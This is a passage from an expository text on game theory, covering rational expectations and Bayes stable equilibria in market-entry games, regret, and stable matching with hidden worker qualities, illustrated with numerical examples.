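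Minelli and Polemarchakis also studied *veto games*, in which each player can guarantee a certain payoff by refusing to take part, and no outcome gives one player more than that without giving another less. For example, suppose that a share is worth 100 or 50 with equal probability and only one of two traders knows which. They can trade it at 75 for a fee of 1 each, and either can guarantee 0 by refusing. Their payoffs add up to −2 if they trade and to 0 otherwise, so in any equilibrium both get 0 and they never trade. When both traders refuse whatever the share is worth, their refusals reveal nothing, so this BNE is also an equilibrium with rational expectations.

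This is a version of a known argument that differences in information alone cannot make people trade. It needs what Minelli and Polemarchakis call a *strong* veto game, in which all players get at least their guaranteed payoffs only if everyone refuses. Without the fee, traders who are indifferent about a bet can still make it, even with rational expectations.

### Agreement and herds

When people have the same interests, seeing each other's actions leads them to do the same thing. In another of Minelli and Polemarchakis's examples, several people guess an unknown number, and each is paid according to how close their guess is. Their guesses can differ in a BNE because they have different information, but with rational expectations they are all the same.

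Minehart and Scotchmer (1999), in *Ex Post Regret and the Decentralized Sharing of Information*, applied rational expectations to social learning, the study of how people learn from others' choices. Like Minelli and Polemarchakis, they defined equilibrium through the players' strategies, as Koh notes. They also studied herds, in which everyone makes the same choice.

The absence of regret leads to herds. Suppose a market is worth the same to two firms, neither is affected by the other's presence, and in some stable outcome firm 1 is in and firm 2 is out. Whichever signal it has, firm 1 does not expect to lose by being in, so the average gain from being in markets with this outcome cannot be negative. Firm 2 does not expect to gain by being in, whichever signal it has, so the average cannot be positive. The average must then be exactly zero, which happens only by coincidence. Otherwise, both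 firms are in or both are out.

Firms that herd can end up in a bad market. Suppose a market is equally likely to be good, earning each firm in it 1.2, or bad, losing each firm 1. Each firm's research is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. One favourable report and one unfavourable report cancel out, so a firm that knows of both expects to earn 0.1. In one rational expectations equilibrium (REE), both firms are in the market unless both reports are unfavourable. In 64% of bad markets, both firms are therefore in and neither wants to leave.

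In better-known models of herding, people choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. *Social learning equilibria* (2012) instead uses a static equilibrium, which it describes as conceptually very close to REE, and finds that herding is a general feature of interaction among rational agents, whether or not they move in a fixed order.

### Asking the players what they know

An informed firm may gain by hiding what it knows. The conditions so far that let actions depend on other players' information do not account for this. Forges and Minelli (1998), in *Self-Fulfilling Mechanisms in Bayesian Games*, address it with a mechanism that asks players for their information and then prescribes an action to each. The mechanism is *self-fulfilling* if players report honestly and no player gains by deviating alone, given what the prescribed actions reveal.

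What the players see can vary by application. In earlier work, Forges and Minelli let the actions generate a public signal. In a market game, where the actions are offers to trade, that signal is the list of prices. They proved that self-fulfilling mechanisms then lead to the same allocations of goods as Radner's REE, which gives Radner's idea a foundation in game theory.

Self-fulfilling mechanisms correspond to what the two economists call inert solutions of the game that players repeat forever. *Self-Fulfilling Mechanisms in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1994) shows that a self-fulfilling mechanism can achieve every Nash equilibrium payoff in two classes of two-person repeated games, those in which only one player has private information and those with private values. The mechanism's public signal describes the players' strategies.

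Honest reporting is easy to obtain in the two-type entry game. Suppose that when both shocks are good, the mechanism puts firm 1 in the market with probability $p$ and firm 2 otherwise. If firm 1 has a good shock and reports it, it earns 0.6 whenever firm 2's shock is bad, and with probability $p$ when firm 2's shock is good. If it reports a bad shock instead, it can still earn 0.6 by entering when firm 2's shock is bad, but it earns nothing when firm 2's shock is good. Lying therefore never helps, whatever $p$ is.

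In the informed-leader game, whether a self-fulfilling mechanism exists depends on whether firm 1 can disobey the mechanism after lying to it. The only candidate mechanism has both firms enter good markets and neither enter bad ones. If firm 1 must follow the mechanism's instructions after it reports, it tells the truth, because in a good market it earns 1 by being honest and 0 by calling the market bad. But if it can lie and then act as it likes, it does better to call a good market bad, which keeps firm 2 out, and then enter alone and earn 2. The 1997 article by Forges and Minelli treats self-fulfilling mechanisms as a class of communication equilibria, and the usual definition of those rules out gains from lying and then disobeying. By that standard, the game has no self-fulfilling mechanism, although it has an REE.

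### How strong the conditions are

Ex post equilibrium is the strongest of the conditions on strategies that depend only on a player's own signal. An action that is best for every list of signals is also best on average over the lists consistent with the actions a player sees, so every ex post equilibrium is posterior optimal. Posterior optimal strategies are in turn best on average over the actions the others might take, so they form a BNE.

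Posterior optimal strategies also satisfy Minelli and Polemarchakis's definition, which allows more strategies because it lets a player's strategy respond to what others do. Leaving aside the circular cases, the equilibria under their definition are REE, but they need not be BNE, as the two entry games show.

| Condition | A player's action can depend on | What a player sees before any change of mind | Two-type entry game | Informed-leader game |
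|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post equilibrium | own signal | everyone's signals and actions | none exists | none exists |
| Posterior optimality | own signal | everyone's actions | none exists | none exists |
| Bayesian Nash | own signal | nothing | both in with probability 1/4 | firm 1 alone in good markets |
| Game with rational expectations | own signal and others' actions | everyone's actions | one firm has priority | both in good markets |
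| Self-fulfilling mechanism | everyone's honest reports | what the actions reveal | any $p$ | both in good markets if liars must then obey, otherwise none |
| REE with outcome functions | everyone's signals | everyone's actions | any $p$ | both in good markets |

In games between a few competitors, often no outcome meets the strictest conditions, because a player's action cannot depend on what the others do.

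### Regret as an emotion

In all these conditions, regret is an incentive to change course. Psychologists and some economists use the word for a painful feeling, which people may try to avoid when they choose. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, build this feeling into the payoffs. In their basic version, a player's utility is

$$\text{payoff}-\theta\times(\text{best payoff in hindsight}-\text{payoff}),$$

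where $\theta$ measures the player's sensitivity to regret. If players do not learn everything after play, they use their beliefs to estimate what the other choices would have earned.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that players' dislike of regret has no effect on equilibrium if the players move at the same time, see all the actions afterwards and have regret of this linear form. The two-type entry game meets these conditions. Suppose a firm has the shock 0.6 and its rival enters half the time. If the firm enters, it earns 0.6 or loses 0.4, and in the second case it also regrets the 0.4, so its expected utility is $0.1-0.2\theta$. If it stays out, it regrets the missed 0.6 when its rival also stays out, so its expected utility is $-0.3\theta$. Entering is better by $0.1(1+\theta)$, so greater sensitivity to regret, $\theta$, increases the advantage of entering without changing the decision.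 Both firms still enter with probability 1/4, and then each has a reason to leave.

Regret can matter if players see less. Suppose a firm that stays out never finds out whether its rival entered. It then regrets only the 0.1 it could have expected to earn, and its utility from staying out is $-0.1\theta$. A firm with $\theta$ above 1 would rather stay out, as long as its rival still enters on a good shock. *Ignorance is Bliss* (2021) makes the more general point that a person averse to regret never wants more information after the choice.

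Chance can have a similar effect even when the firms see everything that happens. In another example by Battigalli and colleagues, two firms can pay a cost between 0.5 and 1 to enter a market with a total revenue of 1. Sensitivity to regret does not affect entry if two entrants share the revenue, but it reduces entry if they are in a patent race that one of them wins at random, because a firm that stays out can never learn whether it would have won. In the race with a cost of 0.75, firms that don't mind regret enter with probability 0.5, while firms with $\theta=1$ enter with probability 0.44.

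With private values, this kind of regret cannot upset a stable outcome. A player who has seen the others' actions knows what each alternative would earn, and none would earn more, so deviating could only lower the payoff and add regret.

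## Stable matching when partners' qualities are hidden

A firm that regrets entering a market can leave by itself, but a worker who wants a different job needs an employer who agrees. Economists study such two-sided choices in *matching theory*, which covers workers and employers, students and universities, and husbands and wives. Koh's outcome function came from this field. Matching theorists also had to work out what to conclude from another person's willingness to deviate, a problem that does not arise when players deviate alone.

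In the simplest model, each firm hires at most one worker. If worker $i$ works for firm $j$ at pay $y$, the worker gets $w_{ij}+y$ and the firm gets $r_{ij}-y$. The numbers $w_{ij}$ and $r_{ij}$ include everything except pay, such as training for the worker and output for the firm, so pay can be negative. Anyone without a partner gets 0. An outcome specifies who works for whom and at what pay. It is stable if nobody would rather be alone and there is no *blocking pair*, meaning a worker and a firm who would both be better off together, at some level of pay, than they are now.

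Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proved in 1971 that if everybody knows all the payoffs, a stable outcome exists, and any stable outcome gives the workers and firms together the highest possible total payoff. If another matching gave a higher total, some worker and firm matched there could both do better by pairing up and splitting the gain.

### A worker who offers to move

Now suppose workers know their own quality but firms know only the quality of the workers they employ. Firm 1 has quality 1 and employs Ann. Firm 2 has quality 2 and employs Ben, and everybody knows that Ben's quality is 2. Ann's quality is 3, but firm 2 thinks it could be 1 or 3. The worker values a job at the sum of the worker's and the firm's qualities, and the firm values it at their product. Pay is zero in both jobs.

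Firm 2 gets 4 from Ben and would get 6 from Ann, and Ann would get 5 at firm 2 instead of 4. If everybody knew Ann's quality, she and firm 2 would be a blocking pair. But a worker of quality 1 would also want to move, and firm 2 would get only 2 from that worker. The first two rows of the table show that offering different pay does not help.

| A job is worth to the worker | Ann's quality | Ann gets at firm 1 | Ann gets at firm 2 | She gains by moving if |
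|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sum of the qualities | 3 | 4 | $5+y$ | $y>-1$ |
| the sum of the qualities | 1 | 2 | $3+y$ | $y>-1$ |
| the product of the qualities | 3 | 3 | $6+y$ | $y>-3$ |
| the product of the qualities | 1 | 1 | $2+y$ | $y>-1$ |

In the last two rows, the only changed assumption is that a better firm is worth more to a better worker. Ann can then offer to work for firm 2 at pay of −2, which would give her 4 instead of 3. A worker of quality 1 would never make that offer, because it would give them 0 instead of 1. Firm 2 can therefore infer that Ann's quality is 3, and it gets 8 by accepting.

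### Removing outcomes round by round

Liu, Mailath and colleagues (2013), in *Stable Matching with Incomplete Information*, from which the first version of the example comes, count an outcome as unstable only if a worker and a firm would both gain by matching whatever the firm might reasonably believe. They start with every combination of an outcome and a list of worker qualities in which nobody would rather be alone. Let $t_i$ be the quality of worker $i$, who now works for firm $k$ at pay $y_i$, and let firm $j$ now employ worker $l$ at pay $y_l$. The combination drops out if there is some pay $y$ at which the worker gains,

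$$w_{ij}(t_i)+y>w_{ik}(t_i)+y_i,$$

and at which the firm also gains,

$$r_{ij}(t_i')-y>r_{lj}(t_l')-y_l,$$

for every list of qualities $t'$ that

- remains in the set together with the same outcome,
- agrees with what firm $j$ knows about its own worker, and
- would make worker $i$ willing to move.

They then apply the same test to the combinations that are left, and repeat it until nothing more drops out.

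In the first version of Ann's example, the combination in which her quality is 1 never drops out, because it would be stable even if everyone knew everything. Firm 2 can therefore never rule it out, so the combination in which her quality is 3 also stays.

The later rounds matter when firms can learn from others not having moved. Liu and colleagues give an example with three firms, of qualities 2, 4 and 5, in which a job is worth the product of the firm's and the worker's qualities to each of them. The firms employ workers of qualities 1, 3 and 2 at pay of 0, 4 and −4 respectively. Everybody knows that the workers' qualities are 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

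Suppose the middle firm, which now gets 8, considers hiring the top firm's worker at pay of −1. It would get 9 if that worker's quality is 2 but only 5 if it is 1. A worker of either quality would want to move, so in the first round the middle firm can't be sure of gaining. But if the top firm's worker had quality 1, the bottom firm's worker would have quality 2. The top firm would know that the bottom firm's worker had quality of at least 2, and could have hired that worker at zero pay. The worker would have got 10 instead of 4, and the top firm at least 10 instead of 9. Since this hire has not happened, the top firm's worker must have quality 2, and the middle firm gains by hiring that worker.

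Every outcome that would be stable if everybody knew the workers' qualities passes this test, so stable outcomes always exist. They can be inefficient. In the first version of Ann's example, the total payoff is 15 but would be 16 if she and Ben swapped places. Liu and colleagues prove that all stable outcomes are efficient if payoffs rise with quality and if moving to a better firm raises both the worker's own payoff and the total payoff by more when the worker is better. A good worker can then find a level of pay that only workers at least as good would accept, as Ann did in the second version.

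Even then, equally good workers can earn different amounts. Suppose two firms of quality 2 each employ a worker of quality 2, one at pay of 2 and the other at pay of 4, and a job is again worth the product of the two qualities to each side. The second firm would like to replace its worker with the cheaper one at pay of, say, 3. But if it thinks the cheaper worker's quality might be 1, it risks a loss, because a worker of quality 1 would also accept.

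Liu and colleagues interpret this test from the viewpoint of an analyst who does not know what firms believe, and who therefore rejects an outcome only when certain that a pair would leave. The test can make firms look like extreme pessimists, but it does not assume that they are. *Stable matching under forward-induction reasoning* (Pomatto, 2022) derives the same set of stable outcomes from a game in which workers make binding offers and firms accept or reject them. The firms maximise their expected payoffs. They expect no offers, and if one comes, they assume that the worker who made it was as rational as the offer allows.

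A more basic objection is that firms can often learn about a worker before hiring them. *Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (2025) argues that an outcome is not robust if it lasts only because a pair cannot learn about each other. If firm 2 could test Ann before dismissing Ben, it would hire her in both versions of the example.

### Beliefs before and after an offer

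An analyst can say much more about what firms should believe if the firms know how common each quality is. Liu (2020) assumes a common prior $\psi(t)$ over lists of worker qualities and a *matching function* $M$, which gives the outcome $M(t)$ for each list $t$. The firms know this function, as players know the outcome function in a rational expectations equilibrium. Unlike in the earlier work, a firm does not automatically know its own worker's quality.

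Each firm has two kinds of belief. While nobody proposes a change, a firm that sees the outcome $o$ updates the prior as those players do, so it considers only the lists of qualities that lead to $o$.

Now suppose a worker and the firm consider matching at some pay. Let $D$ be the set of lists for which the worker would gain. The firm should then also exclude every list outside $D$:

$$\Pr(t\mid o,D)=\frac{\psi(t)}{\sum_{t'\in D:\,M(t')=o}\psi(t')}\qquad\text{if } M(t)=o \text{ and } t\in D.$$

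Liu calls beliefs that follow these two rules *Bayesian consistent*. The second rule cannot be applied if no list satisfies both conditions, but in that case the worker would never agree to the move. The firm also uses the second belief to reconsider what its current worker is worth.

Without such rules, almost any outcome could be stable, because a firm could believe that any worker who approaches it is of very low quality, even if such a worker would have no reason to approach it.

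In the first version of Ann's example, let $q$ be the prior probability that her quality is 3, and suppose that she works for firm 1 at zero pay whatever her quality. The outcome then reveals nothing about her quality, and neither does her willingness to move, because both types want to move at any pay above −1. Firm 2 expects $2+4q-y$ from hiring her at pay $y$, compared with 4 from Ben. If $q$ is more than 1/4, firm 2 gains by hiring her at pay just above −1, so the outcome is unstable. Under the test of Liu and colleagues, it is stable however likely Ann is to have quality 3.

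Firms can sometimes keep the same matching stable by changing the pay. If $q$ is 0.4 and firm 1 pays Ann 0.7 while firm 2 still pays Ben nothing, firm 2 can attract Ann only at pay above −0.3, so it would expect less than 3.9 from hiring her. But if $q$ is more than 1/2, no level of pay can stabilize a matching in which Ann works for firm 1 whatever her quality.

That limit has an economic meaning. If Ann and Ben changed places, the total payoff would rise by 1 if her quality is 3 and fall by 1 if it is 1, so on average the change is worthwhile only if $q$ is above 1/2. Liu calls a matching *Bayesian efficient* if no other would give a higher expected total, given what the outcome reveals. He proves that every stable matching with Bayesian-consistent beliefs is Bayesian efficient if either of these conditions holds:

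- The workers' payoffs do not depend on their own hidden qualities, for example because they care only about pay.
- Each worker's payoff before pay is the sum of one part that depends on the worker's quality and another that depends on the employer, and every worker has a job.

The first version of Ann's example meets the second condition. Liu also proves the result for markets with unemployed workers, provided that payoffs have this additive form, that the types of worker firms prefer also gain most from working, and that beliefs about different workers are independent. If a firm's payoff does not depend on hidden qualities, as when sellers care only about the price, stable outcomes are the same as if everybody knew everything.

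The conditions are needed, as another of Liu's examples shows. A firm employs a worker who is worth 1 to it and does not mind working for nothing. It could instead hire a second worker, who is equally likely to be good or bad. The good type is worth 5 to the firm but finds the job a burden, at a cost of 1. The bad type costs the firm 2 but gets 1 from enjoying the job. Hiring the second worker would raise the expected total value to the firm and worker from 1 to 1.5. But the good type accepts only pay above 1, which the bad type would also accept, so the firm would expect less than 0.5 and keeps its present worker.

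Liu's stable matchings always exist, but some markets have none in which workers would reveal their qualities honestly. Suppose a single worker's cost of working is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the worker is worth 0.5 to the only firm if the cost is 0 and 1.2 if it is 1. The firm must hire the low-cost worker, because both gain at pay of 0.25 and the firm would gain at that pay whatever the worker's type. If it hired only that type, an unemployed worker would be known to have the high cost, and the firm and worker could agree on pay of 1.1. Stability therefore requires the firm to hire both types. If pay depended on what the worker said, a low-cost worker would claim to have the high cost. If pay were the same for both types, it would have to be at least 1 for the high-cost worker to accept and at most 0.85, the worker's average value, for the firm to avoid a loss. Liu accepts this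 conflict because he views stability as a summary of a longer process in which workers do more than report their type once.

### Firms that disagree about the odds

Wang (2022), in *Essays on Games with Incomplete Information*, takes a position between these two theories. Each firm uses one belief of its own to evaluate every possible offer, but firms do not have to share a prior or know a matching function. If a worker does not accept an offer that the firm wanted to make, the firm must rule out, where it can, any type of worker who would have accepted it. Like Liu and colleagues, Wang repeatedly removes the outcomes that no such beliefs support. The outcomes that remain are the *rationalizable stable outcomes*.

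Holding a single belief makes a difference when a firm considers several workers. In Wang's example, a firm with no employee knows that at least one of two workers is good. A good worker is worth 16 to the firm and has a cost of working of 5, while a bad one is worth 1 and has a cost of 2. Under the test of Liu and colleagues, the firm can remain without a worker, because it can suspect that whichever worker it considers is the bad one. With a single belief, however, it cannot think that both workers are more likely to be bad than good, so it expects at least one of them to be worth 8.5 or more on average. It therefore hires that worker at pay of 6, which either type would accept.

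Firms can still hold different beliefs. Liu describes a worker who is worth 2 to firm 1 and does not mind where they work. Depending on the worker's type, they are worth 5 to firm 2 and nothing to firm 3, or the reverse. If firms 2 and 3 share a belief, one of them expects at least 2.5 from the worker and can outbid firm 1. Under Wang's definition, each can be convinced that the worker is the type that suits the other, so the worker can stay with firm 1.

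Wang proves that an outcome is rationalizable stable exactly when a stable matching function can produce it in some larger model, where firms may receive extra signals and disagree about probabilities. This resembles Koh's theorem that Bayes stable equilibrium (BSE) covers rational expectations equilibria under all richer information. But Koh keeps the common prior, whereas Wang's outcomes depend only on what firms know for certain.

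This freedom lets bad matches survive. In one of Wang's examples, a firm pays 5 to a worker who is worth only 2 to it, because it is nearly sure that the worker is worth 10. A better worker is available, but no offer from that worker can correct the firm's mistake about the worker it employs. If firms learn the quality of the workers they employ, Wang's stable outcomes are among those of Liu and colleagues, and the efficiency result for better workers and better firms applies.

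A simpler approach fixes the firms' beliefs in advance. Wang reports that Bikhchandani did this by letting firms update the prior only on a worker's willingness to move, and that Alston showed that such markets often have no stable outcome.

### Why lone deviators need no second belief

In a BSE, a player uses the same belief to evaluate their current action and any alternative. They have already learned what the outcome reveals, and they learn nothing new from their own decision to switch, which needs nobody else's consent. A blocking pair forms only if both partners agree, and one partner's agreement can reveal information that the other lacks. For example, if firm 2 in the informed-leader game could enter only by buying firm 1's outlet, firm 1's willingness to sell cheaply would suggest that the market was bad.

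Liu makes the same comparison within matching theory. In a *competitive equilibrium*, every possible job has a posted wage, and each worker and firm chooses the best option at those wages without considering whether the other side would accept. Firms use only the beliefs they hold before any offer, and Liu proves that these matchings are always Bayesian efficient. In the example with two workers and one firm, the firm would want to switch to the second worker at any posted wage below 0.5, and the bad type would want the job at any wage above −1. Every wage meets at least one of these conditions, so the inefficient matching is not a competitive equilibrium. It is stable against pairs because the firm takes into account who would accept.

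A firm can also learn from its own worker's consent to leave that the worker is a poor match. In another example of Liu's, two firms each employ one worker at zero pay. With probability 1/2, independently for each worker, the worker suits their firm and is worth 7 to it. Otherwise, the worker costs the firm 1, and both the worker and the other firm would gain 1 if the worker moved there. Each firm expects 3 from its own worker, so neither would replace them with the other's. But if both workers are in the wrong place, all four can agree to swap. Each firm learns from its worker's willingness to leave that it is losing 1, so it accepts a replacement worth 1. Larger groups can therefore upset matchings that no pair can when qualities are hidden, which cannot happen when everybody knows the payoffs.

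The inference becomes circular again if both sides have private information. Liu (2022), in *Stability and Efficiency of Two-Sided Matching Markets*, considers a worker and a firm that are each good or bad with equal probability. Each gets 5 from matching if both are good and loses 1 otherwise. If each believes the other is bad with probability 0.9, even the good types expect to lose 0.4 and refuse to match. Since no type is then willing to match, neither side can learn from the other's willingness, and Bayes' rule does not rule out these beliefs. Liu therefore proposes a stronger condition, in which the two can base their beliefs on a claim that would be true if both believed it. A good worker can say that they are good and propose a match on condition that the firm is good too. Only a good worker would gain from this proposal, so a good firm has no reason to doubt it.

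## How players could come to a stable outcome

The definitions of stability identify outcomes that no player wants to leave, but they do not explain how players reach such an outcome or how one player's private information comes to affect what the others do. Economists raised this objection to rational expectations equilibrium (REE) in asset markets long before Koh adapted REE to games.

### How private information gets into an outcome

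In Radner's equilibrium, prices reveal what every trader knows. Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik (1982), in *Revelation of Information in Strategic Market Games*, objected that the theory does not describe how each trader's information gets into the prices. They also recalled Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox. If prices reveal everything, a well-informed trader does no better than anyone else, so nobody will pay for information and the prices will have nothing to reveal.

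The paradox is milder in entry games, because information also helps firms avoid bad markets. In the informed-leader game, each firm expects a payoff of 0.5 in the REE if firm 1 knows whether the market is good, and 0 if neither firm knows. So research is worth 0.5 to firm 1, but firm 2 gains as much without paying. In the Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE), the same research is worth 1 to firm 1 and nothing to firm 2. At a price of 0.7, firm 1 would buy it only if it expected firm 2 not to learn from its choices.

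Dubey and colleagues proposed a market that opens twice. In the first period, traders act only on their private information. They then see the prices and trade again. Well-informed traders can profit in the first period, before prices reveal what they know. Similarly, a farmer might sell his wheat at the market price, learn from that price what he should have planted, and plant differently the next year.

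If there are so many traders that none can affect prices, this market has equilibria in almost all versions of the model. First-period prices reveal all the information, and better-informed traders end up better off. With a limited number of traders, however, there are also equilibria in which some traders hide their information in the first period, and these are not rare exceptions. Dubey and colleagues concluded that prices reveal information reliably only under perfect competition. Two restaurant chains are much closer to the case with a limited number of traders.

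The equilibria with hidden information in the paper's model depend on threats, but an informed firm can have a simpler reason to hide what it knows. Suppose that the two firms in the informed-leader game choose twice, that changing their choices is free, and that the first period accounts for a share $\lambda$ of total profits. If firm 1 enters a good market at once, firm 2 joins it in the second period, and firm 1 earns $2\lambda+(1-\lambda)=1+\lambda$. If firm 1 stays out at first, firm 2 concludes that the market is bad and stays out too. Firm 1 can then enter alone in the second period and earn $2(1-\lambda)$, which is more than $1+\lambda$ if $\lambda<1/3$.

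Firm 1 therefore reveals what it knows only if the first period is long enough relative to the second. If the two periods are equally long, firm 1 reveals its information and still benefits from having it. Its expected payoff before learning the state of the market is 0.75, compared with 0.25 for firm 2. If the second period is more than twice as long as the first, firm 1 would rather wait. If the firms can keep revising their choices indefinitely, waiting only postpones firm 1's profits, because firm 2 will follow whenever firm 1 enters.

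### Traders who gain by lying

Another way to test an equilibrium concept is to write down a game with explicit moves and check whether its equilibria lead to the outcomes the concept predicts. The usual standard is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player's plan is optimal at every point of the game, given beliefs that follow from the other players' plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Glycopantis, Muir and Yannelis (2005) showed in *Non-implementation of rational expectations as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium* that a rational expectations equilibrium can fail this test.

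In the paper's example, two people trade two goods, and each person's utility is the square root of the product of the amounts they end up with. There are three equally likely states. Each person knows only what they own.

| State | Person 1 owns | Person 2 owns | Utilities in the REE |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 4.53 and 4.85 |
| b | 7 and 1 | 1 and 7 | 4 and 4 |
| c | 4 and 1 | 1 and 7 | 2.93 and 3.40 |

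In the only REE, the prices reveal the state. In state b, each person ends up with 4 units of each good. Suppose the state is a, but person 2 claims to own only 7 units of the second good. Person 1 cannot tell a from b and trades as if the state were b. Person 2 then has 4 units of the first good and 7 of the second, including the 3 hidden units. Person 2's utility is 5.29 instead of 4.85, and person 1's is 4 instead of 4.53. In Glycopantis and colleagues' game, person 1 says what they own, person 2 hears this and answers, and a contract sets the trade. Person 2 always claims to own 7 units, so the players do not reach the REE.

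This result depends on the rules of the game. In *On the equivalence of rational expectations equilibrium with perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, Qin and Yang (2019) built a different sequential game, whose order of moves closely follows the standard model of competitive markets. In that game, the REE allocations are equivalent to the perfect Bayesian equilibrium allocations.

Large numbers of traders help too, though not always. *Existence, incentive compatibility and efficiency of the rational expectations equilibrium* (2012) describes an economy with a continuum of traders whose signals are independent given the overall state. In this economy, REE exist and are efficient, and nobody gains by lying. *Incentive compatibility of rational expectations equilibrium in large economies* (2013) gives a counterexample in which the price depends on every individual's private information, and proposes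 considering only prices that depend on the overall state. Huang (2021) showed in *Incentive compatible self-fulfilling mechanisms and rational expectations* that in large finite economies, self-fulfilling mechanisms that give people no reason to lie lead approximately to REE allocations. But none of these results applies to two firms that each have a large effect on the other.

Entry games have a different safeguard against players hiding what they know. Person 2 can hide 3 units of a good without losing anything, but a firm cannot hide that it operates a restaurant. To conceal good news about a market, the firm has to stay out and forgo the profit. How much profit it loses depends on how soon the choices become final.

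### Choices that players can take back

Chakravorti and Conley (1996) studied games in which players choose or discuss actions in several public rounds that do not affect payoffs, and then play a final round that is binding. They asked whether one can find the equilibria without regret by looking only at the final round.

Whether the preliminary rounds matter depends on what players must not regret. If they must not regret any move, the rounds are irrelevant, and the equilibria are exactly those that satisfy Green and Laffont's posterior condition in the one-shot game. The rounds do matter if players must not regret an *assessment* (in game theory, a plan together with the beliefs behind it).

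Neither entry game has posterior optimal strategies, so preliminary rounds cannot produce an equilibrium in which nobody regrets a move. They can still lead to a stable outcome if a player changes its choice between rounds. In the two-type game, suppose that each firm first announces whether it plans to enter, and that firm 2 withdraws if both announce entry. A firm with shock 0.6 announces entry, a firm with shock −0.5 does not, and neither can gain by announcing otherwise. The binding choices are then those of the REE in which firm 1 has priority.

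Preliminary rounds do not help in the informed-leader game. In a good market, firm 1 earns 2 if firm 2 stays out and 1 if firm 2 enters, so firm 1 will announce whatever it would announce in a bad market. Firm 2 never becomes confident enough to enter, and the binding round produces the BNE, in which firm 1 is alone in good markets. Firm 2 needs to know what firm 1 knows in this game, whereas in the two-type game it needs to know only what firm 1 will do.

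### Playing the same game many times

Forges and Minelli looked for a process in repeated play that could lead players to a stable outcome. A self-fulfilling mechanism collects reports from the players, but in a long game no one has to collect them, because the players can communicate the same information through their early moves.

Forges and Minelli showed in 1994 that self-fulfilling mechanisms can achieve every Nash equilibrium payoff, and their theorem covers both entry games if the firms repeat them forever. But the theorem applies to the repeated game as a whole, where players can punish each other, and this also makes possible some outcomes that are unstable in Koh's sense.

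Suppose that both firms have a shock of 1.2 and that $k=-1$, so that each earns 1.2 alone and 0.2 alongside its rival. The only stable outcome is for both to be in the market. In a repeated game, they could instead take turns, each earning 0.6 a period on average, and agree that if either enters out of turn, both will be in the market from then on. A firm that enters out of turn earns 0.2 instead of nothing in that period, but only 0.2 in every later period. By my calculation, taking turns is an equilibrium as long as each firm values a profit in the next period at least a fifth as much as the same profit now. An economist who saw only one firm in this market would wrongly conclude that the market was too small for two.

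### Learning from moves and from their absence

Matching theory has the clearest results on how people reach stability step by step. Chen and Hu (2020), in *Learning by matching*, start a job market with any assignment of workers to firms and any information that firms may have about workers' qualities. A worker and a firm that would both gain by pairing up are chosen at random, counting only offers on which the firm is sure to gain. They pair up, everyone updates what they know, and the process repeats.

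Firms learn in three ways: by seeing the quality of a worker they have just hired, by seeing others rematch, and by seeing that others do not. In one example, firm A has quality 4 and employs Carla, and firm B has quality 3 and employs Dan. Everybody knows that the qualities of Carla and Dan are (3, 4), (3, 2) or (1, 2), and each firm also knows its own worker's quality. The true pair is (3, 4). Workers receive no wages. A job is worth the firm's quality times the worker's quality to the firm, and the same to the worker, plus 4 if the qualities are equal.

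Firm A gets 12 from Carla. It would get 16 from Dan if his quality is 4 but only 8 if it is 2. Dan would want to move in both cases, so firm A can't infer his quality from his willingness to move, and at first it does nothing. But if Dan's quality were 2, Carla and firm B would have paired up, since she would get 13 instead of 12 and firm B would get 9 instead of 6. When this doesn't happen, firm A concludes that Dan's quality is 4 and hires him.

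Chen and Hu proved that this process reaches a stable state with probability one if every possible move has a positive probability, because some finite sequence of moves leads to stability from any starting point. The result requires pay to be in whole units, such as pennies. The article also includes a version in which firms use probabilities instead of considering only the worst case. *Bayesian stable states* (Chen and Hu, 2024) then extended Liu's definition of stability to markets in which firms have different information, including what they have learned during the process.

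A similar process works in the two-type entry game if firms look only one step ahead. Chance repeatedly picks a firm, which can then enter or leave. From any starting point, the market reaches a stable outcome after at most three changes. If both firms have the shock 0.6 and both are in, the first one picked leaves. If chance is equally likely to pick either, the result is the REE with $p=1/2$, so here the process also explains where the outcome function comes from.

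In the informed-leader game, firm 1 enters if the market is good, and firm 2 sees this and follows. But if both firms start in the market, firm 2 can learn from firm 1's presence only if it knows that firm 1 has had a chance to leave. If the game has no stable outcome, as when one firm wants to avoid its rival and the other wants to follow, the firms never stop changing their actions.

Players who go through such a process may remember more than the final outcome. Bayes stable equilibrium (BSE) still applies, because what they remember counts as extra signals, which Koh's Theorem 1 allows for. The final outcomes of any process therefore form a BSE if the players' beliefs are correct and the process ends only when no player expects to gain by switching actions, given everything that player has seen.

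This argument assumes that the process ends and that players do not try to influence it. Koh wrote in 2023 that a non-cooperative foundation for his concepts, one based on explicit moves by self-interested players, remained an open question. He could imagine an adjustment process that converges to stable outcomes but did not yet know how to formalise it. In the informed-leader game, a formal version would have to account for a firm delaying its entry to mislead its rival.

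### Rivals who fight back

The example of firms taking turns shows that rivals' reactions, which BSE and REE leave out, can keep an unstable outcome in place. These reactions can also threaten a stable outcome if firm 2 in the two-type game enters in the hope of driving out firm 1 when both have good shocks.

Suppose that profits are yearly and the interest rate is 5%. Each firm loses 0.4 a year while both are in the market. A firm alone in the market earns 0.6 a year, which has a present value of 12. Entering would be profitable for firm 2 if it were sure that firm 1 would leave within about 18 years.

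But firm 1 can reason in the same way and hold out. In one equilibrium of such a fight, each firm has about a one-in-thirty chance of leaving each year. Staying another year costs a firm 0.4 and gives it a one-in-thirty chance of gaining 12, so it is indifferent between staying and leaving. Firm 2 therefore expects to gain nothing from a fight and has no reason to start one. In other equilibria, firm 1 leaves at once, so firm 2 would enter. The stable outcome therefore survives only if firm 2 does not expect firm 1 to give up easily.

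An economist could also mistake a fight of this kind for a stable outcome. If the two firms entered at the same time by accident, random exit would take 15 years on average to leave only one. The economist might therefore see both firms in the market for ten years in a row, even though each would be better off leaving if it had no hope of outlasting the other.

### When changing course is expensive

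Koh treats the cost of entering or leaving as negligible. In an appendix, Koh notes that such costs would make deviations less attractive but would not affect the form of outcome functions or the theorem that links BSE to REE. To see how much they matter, let $c_i(a_i,a_i')$ be the yearly interest on player $i$'s cost of switching from $a_i$ to $a_i'$. The obedience condition becomes

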